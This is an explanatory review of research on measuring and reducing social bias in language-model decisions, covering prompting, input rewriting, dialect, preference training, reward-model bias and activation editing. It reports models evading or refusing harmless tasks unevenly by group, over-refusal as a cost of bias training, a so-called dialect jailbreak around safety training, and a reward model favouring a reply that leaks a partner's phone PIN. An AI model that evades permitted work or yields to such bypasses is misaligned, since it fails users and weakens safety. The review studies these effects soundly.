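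One prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither reliably reduced the gaps. When pronouns signalled gender, GPT-3.5 showed no significant gender difference in hiring with the ordinary prompt (p = 0.26), but a highly significant one with the diversity statement (p < 10⁻⁸⁶). Asking for reasons also made the models between 15% and 40% less likely to hire candidates overall, which a company would miss if it tracked only the gap between groups.

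Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias as 1 minus the p-value, which is a poor way to compare prompts. A p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the gap, and a modest gap can score 0.99 while an enormous one scores 1.00. The difference in hiring rates would have been more informative.

An instruction worked better in *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of caste bias in matchmaking. The researchers took 200 anonymous profiles from an Indian marriage website and changed only the stated caste and income. Five models then rated each match from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste with a traditional family. All five showed caste bias of some kind.

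For two of the models, the researchers repeated the audit with an instruction to avoid prejudice and ignore caste labels. This is how much higher same-caste matches scored than other matches:

| Model | Point of view | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Man | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Llama 4 | Woman | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| BharatGPT | Man | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| BharatGPT | Woman | 0.53 | 0.16 |

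The instruction removed about a third of Llama's gap. Most of that reduction came from a smaller bonus for belonging to the same caste, while ratings still fell as the distance between the two castes grew. An evaluator who looks only at the average gap would miss this remaining pattern, so a test should compare every pairing of groups that has enough data.

These prompts stated caste openly, so the audit tested whether models obey an instruction to ignore a label. It did not test how they respond to hints of caste. The prompts also still called for the viewpoint of someone from a traditional family, which conflicts with the instruction. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this viewpoint from the models' own bias. Some of the remaining gap may be accurate, since the social acceptance question concerns how relatives would react, and many Indian families object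 to marriages between castes.

### Rewriting the input

A company can edit a signal out before the model makes its decision, instead of telling the model to ignore it. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried this with stigmatising language in medical notes. Such language becomes a proxy for a protected attribute if clinicians use it more often about some groups than others.

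The researchers wrote one neutral case description each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases with wording that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient "is insisting" on that rating. They gave the notes to nine models, which chose among treatments. All nine tended to recommend less intensive care when given the stigmatising versions, and a single stigmatising sentence was enough to shift the decisions significantly.

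The patient's stated race, gender and age had much smaller effects. A pair test that changed only the stated race would therefore have found little effect, even if race affected treatment through the way clinicians write about patients. For this reason, the leakage test varies proxies as well as labels.

For each condition, Huang and colleagues took the model with the largest bias and tested two remedies. In the first, they asked the model to rewrite the note in neutral language, keeping all the clinical facts, and then decide from its rewrite. In the second, they let it reason at length before deciding. Reasoning reduced the bias without removing it, and helped less as the number of stigmatising phrases rose. Rewriting did worse than reasoning. The researchers conclude that models have trouble recognising the language that influences them.

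If the researchers are right, a biased model is poorly suited to editing its own input. They did not try a separate model as the editor because they considered that impractical in a hospital, but it may be practical for a company that already runs a second model as a guardrail.

Rewriting can also add a group signal. DW reports that when a man in India asked ChatGPT to proofread the English in his job application, it also changed his surname to one that signals a higher caste. A company that rewrites applications should at least check that names, dates and qualifications are unchanged.

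### Stated identity and dialect

People rarely tell a chatbot their race, but their writing may reveal it. *Dialect vs Demographics* compared stated identity with dialect as signals of a user's group. Two open models completed 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics, each under six conditions. In three conditions, the user introduced himself as a White, Black or Singaporean man who works in sales. In the other three, the user gave no identity, and the instruction was in standard English, African American English or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

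One of the models, Gemma, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. The other, Qwen, never refused. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals cited a policy or said outright that it couldn't help. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt:

| Condition | Evasions, out of about 2,200 responses |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
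| User says he is White or Singaporean (average) | 424 |
| African American English | 116 |
| Standard English, no introduction | 95 |
| Singlish | 16 |

The paper describes the low evasion counts for dialect prompts as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training. Most of the difference seems to have a simpler explanation, which is that Gemma evaded the task more often whenever users introduced themselves, whatever race they gave. Compared with standard English prompts without an introduction, African American English prompts had no fewer evasions, and only Singlish prompts had clearly fewer.

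Writing in dialect did make responses portray their subjects slightly more negatively than writing in standard English, by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish on a scale from 0 to 1. Users who said they were Black or Singaporean got slightly less negative text than those who said they were White. Deleting the introduction would therefore remove the gap in refusals but leave the small difference in tone caused by dialect. The researchers used dialect only in one short instruction they wrote themselves, so people who write in dialect throughout may get different results.

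Dialect can also influence a model without any visible effect on its text. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured the probabilities that ten open models assign to words. The researchers, who work at Dalhousie University in Canada, used 260 sets of four sentences with the same meaning, in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked each model to judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and recorded how likely it was to continue with adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady". Converted from the study's logarithmic scores, the average changes relative to standard American English were roughly:

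| Variety | Negative adjectives | Positive adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | +17% | −11% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | +13% | +8% |
| Nigerian Standard English | −15% | +5% |

The pattern for African American English is what one would expect from prejudice, and it fits work from 2024 that found such prejudice even in models trained on human feedback. The pattern for Nigerian Pidgin is less clear, because positive adjectives became more likely too. For roommates, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely by similar amounts, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. Some individual words did match stereotypes. "Corrupt" became 68% more likely for tenants who wrote in Pidgin, and "foreign" became 135% more likely for neighbours.

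In Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Orji says that any difference in the responses "has to come from the dialect and nothing else", but the study's own control is less conclusive. When the researchers replaced the dialect sentences with trivial statements, such as liking red or liking blue, the probabilities also changed. The changes for dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. The study's best evidence is that all ten models linked African American English with more negative adjectives for roommates. The 582,400 measurements are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 260 sets of sentences. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

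Abdullah and Orji measured probabilities rather than decisions, and they acknowledge that the two are often only weakly related. A shift of this size would matter most in borderline cases, where a slight preference can decide which answer ranks first. A filter on the finished text would not detect the shift, and filters also make errors on dialect.

### Why group signals survive

A model reads the whole input before it writes anything, so it can infer a person's group, and this can affect its judgement before an output-level correction begins. Abdullah and Orji cite research by Himelstein and colleagues, who found that strongly biased preferences were distinguishable inside ten models before any output appeared. Deleting a name from the input happens earlier but leaves any other clues to the person's group, and adding a fairness instruction leaves all of them in place.

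Even a correction that knows everyone's true group can leave the effect of a proxy intact. Suppose an assistant takes 5 points off the score of anyone it believes to be in Group 2. It recognises 60 of 100 Group 2 applicants from their hobbies, and mistakes 10 of 100 Group 1 applicants for members of Group 2. Group 2 then loses 3 points on average and Group 1 loses 0.5. The company sees a gap of 2.5 points and adds 2.5 to every Group 2 score:

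| Applicants | Number | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2, recognised | 60 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Group 2, not recognised | 40 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Group 1, mistaken for Group 2 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Group 1, others | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The group averages now match, but changing an applicant's hobbies still changes the score by 5 points in either group. The 60 people the assistant penalised get back only half of what they lost, and 40 people it never penalised get a bonus. An audit of group averages would miss the remaining penalty, but testing counterfactual pairs that differ only in hobbies would reveal it.

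A corrector that uses only scores can't do better, because a recognised applicant can get the same score as a weaker one whom the assistant didn't recognise. If it also used the applications, it could estimate and undo the effect of each hobby, though the company would have to find out which hobbies matter.

### Proxies that carry useful information

Some proxies contain information an employer needs, so removing every trace of a group can make decisions worse. Suppose 200 people apply for a customer service job where Mandarin is helpful. Of the 100 Chinese applicants, 80 speak it, and of the 100 others, 10 do. In both groups, 70% of Mandarin speakers and 30% of the rest would do the job well.

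If an assistant's only information is who speaks Mandarin, it makes the fewest errors by accepting all 90 speakers. It wrongly accepts 27 of them and misses 33 suitable people among the rest, an error rate of 30%. If the company deletes languages because they reveal ethnicity, and no other information remains, the assistant makes the fewest errors by rejecting everyone, and its error rate rises to 48%.

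Deleting languages is even riskier if other hints of ethnicity remain. The most accurate rule is then to accept all the Chinese applicants and reject all the others, with an error rate of 36%. By hiding a legitimate qualification, the company would make ethnicity a useful substitute for it. The rule would reject all 10 non-Chinese applicants who speak Mandarin and accept all 20 Chinese applicants who don't.

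A better approach is to keep language skills in the applications and test for leakage among applicants with the same skills. The evaluator could take applications from Mandarin speakers, vary the clubs and hobbies that hint at ethnicity, and see whether the verdict changes. Under this test, the company can prefer Mandarin speakers but can't favor the Chinese applicants among them. Preferring Mandarin speakers would still produce very unequal acceptance rates, so the company must be able to show that the job requires the language.

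In medical notes, one phrase can both stigmatise a patient and state a fact. One stigmatising phrase that Huang and colleagues used describes a patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". In the neutral version, he "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". This removes the judgement, but it also changes "frequently" to "sometimes" and omits that he runs out early, which a doctor would want to know before prescribing more opioids. Some of the difference in treatment that the study attributes to stigma may therefore be a reasonable response to different facts. A rewriter could keep the facts by writing that the patient often takes more than the prescribed dose and finishes his supply early.

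## Training the model against bias

Correcting a model's output does not change how the model judges someone from a hobby or a turn of phrase. Training changes the weights that produce that judgement, so it could in principle remove the bias itself. Researchers can test this by giving the trained model tasks that look nothing like the training examples. If training has removed an association, such as the one between women and nursing, the improvement should carry over to those tasks. The association should return if the model has only learned which answers to avoid.

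### What each method changes

In counterfactual data augmentation, the word-swapping method mentioned earlier, engineers add a gender-swapped copy of each training sentence. If 850 of 1,000 sentences about nurses use "she" and the rest use "he", the resulting 2,000 sentences use each pronoun equally often. A model trained on them has no statistical basis for associating nurses with women. But the method only changes associations that swapping words can alter. No list of word pairs turns a letter that praises warmth into one that praises ambition, and careless swapping also produces sentences about men giving birth.

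A fairness penalty leaves the data alone and changes what training minimises. For the nurse example, it could be

loss = prediction loss + λ · |log(P(she) / P(he))|

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose the next word is always "she" or "he", and 80% of real sentences continue with "she". Without a penalty, the model learns a probability of 0.80. With the penalty, the best probability is 0.80 − λ until it reaches 0.50, so a λ of 0.1 gives 0.70 and any λ of 0.3 or more gives an even split. The price is that the model predicts real text less well, with an average loss of 0.69 on that word instead of 0.50. Min-max fine-tuning, described earlier, also changes the objective.

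Preference training works on whole replies. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies with high scores. With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons, often guided by written principles. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs. Developers use these methods to make models helpful and safe in general, which they call alignment, and bias is only one of the things the raters or principles cover.

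Preference training usually aims for a high reward without moving far from the original model. If r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the pull back towards the original, the ideal result is

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a soft form of rejection sampling. Instead of discarding drafts, training makes each one more or less likely according to its score. Two replies with the same reward keep their relative odds, just as discarding drafts by group left the texts within each group unchanged.

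Here is a made-up case in which a model writes reference letters for a female engineer, β is 0.25, and the raters notice only open sexism:

| Letter | Reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly sexist | 0 | 40% | 1% |
| Praises her warmth, omits her achievements | 1 | 45% | 74% |
| Fair | 1 | 15% | 25% |

Open sexism almost disappears, but the subtly biased letters become more common, because they still outnumber the fair ones three to one. Real training never reaches this ideal exactly. All prompts also share the same weights, so training on one prompt can affect the responses to others, and only experiments can show how much.

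### Praise for the group, prejudice against the dialect

Most of these experiments compare two kinds of bias. Explicit bias is what a model shows when the prompt names a group and asks about it openly. Implicit bias appears when the prompt only hints at the group or tests for bias indirectly.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared the two in 12 models that are now obsolete. They gave the models texts in African American English and standard American English and measured which adjectives the models linked to the writers. They also asked the models directly about African Americans. These were the top five adjectives for the oldest and newest models:

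| | Asked about African Americans | Shown African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

OpenAI had trained GPT-4, but not GPT-2, on human feedback. The researchers compared the adjectives that the models linked to the dialect with stereotypes that Americans had reported in studies since 1933. The models' reactions were more negative than anything in those studies, and closest to the answers from 1933. In hypothetical decisions, the models also matched people who wrote in the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and more often chose the death penalty for a murder defendant whose statement was in the dialect.

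Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism but leaves the underlying racism intact. Their results give stronger support to the claim that the racism remains than to the claim that human feedback teaches models to conceal it. RoBERTa and T5, two older models trained without human feedback, also described African Americans more favourably than people had in any of the studies, yet their associations with the dialect were about as negative as GPT-2's. The gap between overt and covert bias therefore existed before human feedback, which seems to have widened it.

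Raters can easily miss this kind of bias. If a model calls a writer lazy, a rater who sees only that reply can't tell whether the same message in standard English would have received a kinder reply. Preference training compares replies to a single prompt, so, like a filter that checks one text at a time, it doesn't show how the reply would change if the prompt were in another dialect. A developer could address this by scoring replies to counterfactual pairs together.

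### When "black" could be a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Aligned but Blind*, because Meta publishes its Llama 3 models both before and after alignment. They wrote 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes, which link Black people with negativity, guilt and weapons. In an explicit prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In an implicit prompt, they asked the model to pair the words itself.

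| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score near 0% on the explicit test and 50% on the implicit one, so alignment improved the first result and made the second much worse.

To find out why, the researchers studied a smaller Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They took its internal activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this shifted the answer towards colour about as much as activations from prompts that explicitly mentioned colour did. The unaligned model's answers slightly favoured race. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment suppresses biased answers only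 when the model represents a prompt as being about race, and that it also makes the model less likely to do so when the prompt is ambiguous.

But a model that reads "black" as a colour may not be associating the word with Black people. When the researchers replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70-billion-parameter model chose the anti-Black pairing only 38.5% of the time, below an even split. They count the colour pairings as bias because a reader could plausibly take them as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, but the result with names is more relevant to a hiring assistant. The explanation also has a gap, because the researchers looked for the cause of the pattern in the smaller model, which shows only half of it and still agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes after alignment.

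Their remedy was to make the model more aware of race. They fine-tuned the smaller model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" gets an answer about racial groups. They also tried training only some of the model's 32 layers, the successive stages of its computation:

| Layers trained | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Biased answers on BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
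| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early (1–20) | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late (21–32) | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Training the early layers worked best. It also reduced bias on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark, although the training examples had a different form. This is better evidence of a deep change than a lower score on the trained task would be. But the model may have carried over a habit of noticing race. After fine-tuning, it began its answers to the pairing task with phrases about racial perspectives, and Sun and colleagues describe the effect as recognising bias and then suppressing it. The model could still associate "black" with "revolver" but suppress the association on more prompts.

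### Watching both biases during training

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to align two small Llama 3.2 models, training them on human judgements about which of two replies was less harmful. They measured explicit and implicit bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, but implicit bias stayed within a narrow range throughout, neither improving nor worsening.

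In the implicit test, a model fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family", using a list of five men's and five women's names. The score is the share of completed sentences that are stereotypical. Six larger models, all already aligned, scored between 0.73 and 1.00 for gender and occupation, and GPT-4o scored 0.97. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with such sentences, it agreed 26% of the time.

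The study doesn't give a baseline for these scores. A model that picked two names at random would produce a stereotypical sentence 5/10 × 5/9 = 28% of the time. One that always used a name from each group, in random order, would do so 50% of the time. The six models scored between 0.27 and 0.46 for race, so their scores are no evidence of a stereotype. They are far above the explicit scores, which were at most 0.01, but a model can score zero on the explicit test by always answering "neutral", an option the implicit test doesn't have.

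This helps explain why the two studies disagree about alignment. Zhao and colleagues used names to stand for race, and when Sun and colleagues used names, their aligned model showed no anti-Black preference either. The rise to 91.4% seems to be specific to words with two meanings.

The gender associations are harder to dismiss, and they seem to come from the original training on text. Among Llama models that had not yet been aligned, average implicit bias rose with model size and reached about 0.72 at 405 billion parameters, while explicit bias fell to 0.03. A larger model learns the statistics of its text more accurately, such as the fact that most nurses are women, and alignment on judgements of harmfulness puts little pressure on it to unlearn them.

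### Redirected, or just unevenly refused

In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety tools, tested seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their roughly 45,000 prompts covered nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and nationality, across seven tasks that ranged from openly choosing between two groups to filling in blanks. Their main claim is that aligned models resist stereotypes in explicit tasks but reproduce them in implicit ones.

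Their largest example shows the opposite. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose explicitly which of two people should get authority or resources, it refused 22.9% of the prompts and gave the stereotypical answer to the rest. When it completed sentences about members of a group, an implicit task, it refused 1.6% of the prompts, and 57% of its answers were stereotypical. Across all seven models, the explicit choices were also more stereotyped, at 98% compared with 82%.

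Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the claim better. It gave the stereotypical answer only 16% of the time when asked which of two sentences was more plausible. But the first sentence always mentioned the marginalised group, so a preference for the first or second position could by itself have produced a score far from 50%.

A second finding is more convincing. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the models refused negative descriptions more often than positive ones:

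| Type of bias | Refused, negative description | Refused, positive description |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Gender | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% |

When the models did answer, they almost always chose the stereotypical group, whether the description was good or bad. Training here behaves much like an output filter, blocking a small share of the most offensive answers and leaving the other choices unchanged. It also blocks answers calling a Dalit "polluted" more readily than answers calling a Brahmin "pure", although both express the same hierarchy.

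However, some of the answers are fair descriptions of the world. One prompt calls for the person who "was considered pure and sacred", and in the history of caste the correct answer is the Brahmin. A model with no prejudice would still score as stereotyped for giving that answer.

Kumar and colleagues also suggest that developers have worked hardest on the biases with the most benchmarks. Caste has one published benchmark by their count and an average stereotype score of 0.73, while race has seven and a score of 0.61. The pattern is loose, since gender has eight benchmarks and geography has one, yet both score 0.65. Still, a company can't assume that a model with good results on race will also protect against caste bias.

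### What happens when the model reasons first

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used this to test whether implicit bias depends on how much a model deliberates. Their prompts listed words about, for instance, careers and families, and asked the model to label each one with "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means that every label matched the stereotype, and 0 means no preference. They averaged the scores over 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each:

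| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the drop. The Claude row compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off. The weights are identical in both conditions, and the association returns as soon as the reasoning is off, so whatever training made Claude's answers fairer did not erase the stereotype from the weights.

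Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones used neutral words that tend to appear near negative ones, such as "cause", which often appears near "damage". Reasoning did not reduce the models' tendency to treat the neutral words as negative. It also had the least effect on stereotypes about skin tone, where the words "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people. Both results fit Sun and colleagues' proposal that a model suppresses a stereotype once it detects that a social group is involved.

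Developers can't rely on reasoning to reduce bias, since it made no difference for two of the four model families. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant benefit from reasoning across ten aligned models. They also found that models with stronger implicit associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. This is a correlation, but it suggests that word-pairing tests measure something that matters for decisions.

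The length of a model's reasoning may also reflect bias. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people take longer to sort words when the categories go against a stereotype. They gave each model a rule, such as putting men under "family" and women under "career", and then asked it to sort a name like Steve. They counted reasoning tokens instead of measuring reaction time. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association, and three other models showed the same tendency in most of the ten tests.

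The rule determined the correct answer, so the extra reasoning didn't make any answer unfair. The models also needed more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words, which suggests that much of the effect is a response to unfamiliar combinations.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause, and bias came up in 88% of its reasoning. The refusals also point to a difference in training, although both developers trained their models to avoid racism. Nearly all the refusals came in the tests about race. Claude mostly refused rules that followed the stereotype (84% of its refusals), while o3-mini mostly refused rules that went against it (85%), such as those linking Black names with pleasant words and White names with unpleasant ones.

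### How feedback can add bias

Preference training can only be as fair as the judgements it learns from. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse reply, and used rule-based software to translate the prompts and replies into the dialect. A good reward model should still prefer the better reply.

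All 17 reward models did so less often in African American English. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's phone. In standard English the reward model scored a refusal higher, but in the dialect it gave the higher score to the reply that included the number. An assistant trained with that reward model could become less safe for people who write in the dialect, without anyone intending it. Mire and colleagues think part of the reason is that preference data contain very little African American English.

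They also compared the scores for the same reply in both varieties. With machine-translated text, all 17 models scored standard English higher, mostly by a wide margin. With 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. The translated text is probably part of the problem, since speakers of the dialect had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test settles whether the models are biased against the dialect.

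When the prompt was in African American English, every reward model tested preferred a reply in standard English. This preference is less clearly harmful, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

A small bias in the reward can have a large effect on the trained model, because the formula for preference training puts the reward in an exponent. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to write a reply in either variety, the reward for the dialect version is 0.2 lower, and β is 0.1. Training then divides the odds of the dialect version by e², or about 7.4, so its probability falls from 50% to 12%. Mire and colleagues tested only the reward models, so how much of the bias reaches real assistants is still unknown.

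A company that uses a biased reward model to rerank finished drafts has the same problem, but it can replace the reward model the same day. Once training has built the bias into an assistant's weights, removing it takes another round of training, and a company that rents the assistant has to wait for the developer to do that.

### What bias training costs

The easiest way for a model to avoid biased answers is to avoid answering. BBQ therefore includes questions in which the text does say who did what. A model that always answers that it can't tell would get every ambiguous question right and all the others wrong, so an evaluator needs both scores. For example, fine-tuning all layers of the Llama model cut explicit bias to 0.5%, the lowest figure in the study, but 16.8% of its responses then gave no clear answer, sometimes even when the text contained enough information for one. Fine-tuning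 only the early layers kept the share of unclear responses to 3.7%, but left somewhat more explicit bias.

Developers of the leading models seem to have kept needless refusals rare. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, and it reported very low rates of such refusals for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 too. Refusals are only the most visible side effect of training against bias, however. A model can also answer politely but treat groups alike when the right answer differs between them. A fairness penalty on any difference between men and women would also penalize a model for recommending prostate checks only to patients who have a prostate.

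Islam (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, studied a task in which the text should differ in some ways between groups. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote messages in favour of climate action or vaccination, tailored to the reader's age, gender and region. The goal was to keep the messages relevant to each audience without, for example, using a confident tone for men and an emotional one for women.

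A larger model revised the messages, and automatic tests scored each version for several kinds of gap between groups and for how well it suited its audience. Islam then fine-tuned the small model on the best versions and, in some variants, used DPO to make those versions more likely than worse ones. This form of AI feedback builds an output-level correction into the weights, since the model learns to write directly what a rewriter would have produced. The company saves the cost of rewriting every text, but the model can learn the rewriter's mistakes too.

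Here are the results for one of the variants with DPO. The first three rows are gaps between messages for men and women, so lower is better:

| | Climate, before | Climate, after | Vaccination, before | Vaccination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive style | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.844 | 0.927 |
| Formality | 0.071 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| Word associations | 0.900 | 0.398 | 0.385 | 0.481 |
| Suits its audience (higher is better) | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.959 | 0.950 |

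The same recipe narrowed all three gaps for climate messages and widened all three for vaccination messages. Another variant, without DPO, narrowed the gap in persuasive style for vaccination, to 0.747, and widened it for climate, to 0.877. No variant was best on every measure in either domain. Relevance scores fell only slightly in most cases, and the largest drop was from 0.959 to 0.913.

Each system wrote only one message for each combination of traits, which left 120 pairs of messages for comparing genders on climate and 100 on vaccination, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a company that trained its assistant on one kind of text would be unwise to assume that the others had improved too. Islam compared the variants with one another and with the untrained model, but didn't test whether sending out the larger model's revisions would have done better. In Cruz and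 Hardt's experiments on tables of numbers, late correction did about as well as training, but no one has yet made a comparison on that scale for generated text.

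## Editing group information inside a trained model

An engineer can change a language model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. These activations are vectors, or lists of numbers, that each layer computes for every token. If a pattern in those numbers marks an applicant as a woman, removing the pattern should keep later layers from using her gender. The edit happens before the model decides, so it can also act on gender the model has inferred from a hobby or a college. It applies the same rule to every activation, so nobody has to tell the system which group an applicant belongs to.

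### What linear erasure guarantees

Removing group information from a model's internal activations is called concept erasure. The best-understood kind is linear erasure, which protects against classifiers that predict the group from a weighted sum of the activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that such a classifier can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, the groups have the same average activation.

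The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average vector. If two groups have the same average vector, every linear score therefore has the same average in both. Under the usual (convex) training losses, scores with the same average in both groups can't predict group membership better than a constant. Many edits would make the average vectors match, and LEACE computes the one that changes the activations least.

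The guarantee covers averages but not every decision. Suppose a linear score is 0 for everyone in Group 1, 1 for half of Group 2 and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, but a cutoff of 0.5 accepts half of Group 2 and nobody in Group 1.

Belrose and colleagues tested their method on BERT's activations for short biographies, from which a linear classifier had to identify each person's profession. They measured the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, combined across professions:

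| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasing gender | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasing gender and retraining the classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure more than halved the gap, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations undid about two thirds of the improvement. A company that fine-tunes a model after editing it might have the same problem.

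### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a related method called affine concept editing. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about each group and average the activations.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average reaches along u (its projection), and take the midpoint, b.
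4. Move the projection of every new activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the projection of v onto u. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the group averages are (4, 2) and (1, −2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have projections of 4 and −1, and the midpoint is 1.5. An activation of (5, 0) has a projection of 3, so the edit subtracts (3 − 1.5) · u and leaves (4.1, −1.2). Both group averages end up at (2.5, 0), which satisfies the condition for linear erasure.

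Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and every token. They took the averages from short synthetic decision scenarios, not from the résumés they would test. They also divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation before scaling, because this did less damage to some models. With that change, the group averages no longer match exactly, so the support for their version comes from experiments and not from the proof. If the second number in the example varied twice as much as the first, the averages would still be 1.7 apart after the edit, down from 5.

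The midpoint matters too. When they set the projection to zero instead, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

### Bias that came back with realistic prompts

The experiments used 111 real résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The models decided whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and one of these explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

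With bare prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates were about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the racial gap for Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

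Asking the commercial models to give brief reasons before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of similar size remained after deleting the passages on Meta's page that praise a variety of voices and backgrounds, which had been a possible explanation for the direction of the bias.

Other models have the opposite bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models with over 24,000 pairs of applications each. OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.12 points in 2023, Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and neither in 2026. A company can't assume it knows which group its model favours. It would need to know this to give one group a fixed bonus, but not to make an edit that moves both groups to a midpoint.

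In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college signals more than race, but editing along the race direction, which came from unrelated texts, greatly reduced the gap. This is fairly strong evidence that the models were responding to race.

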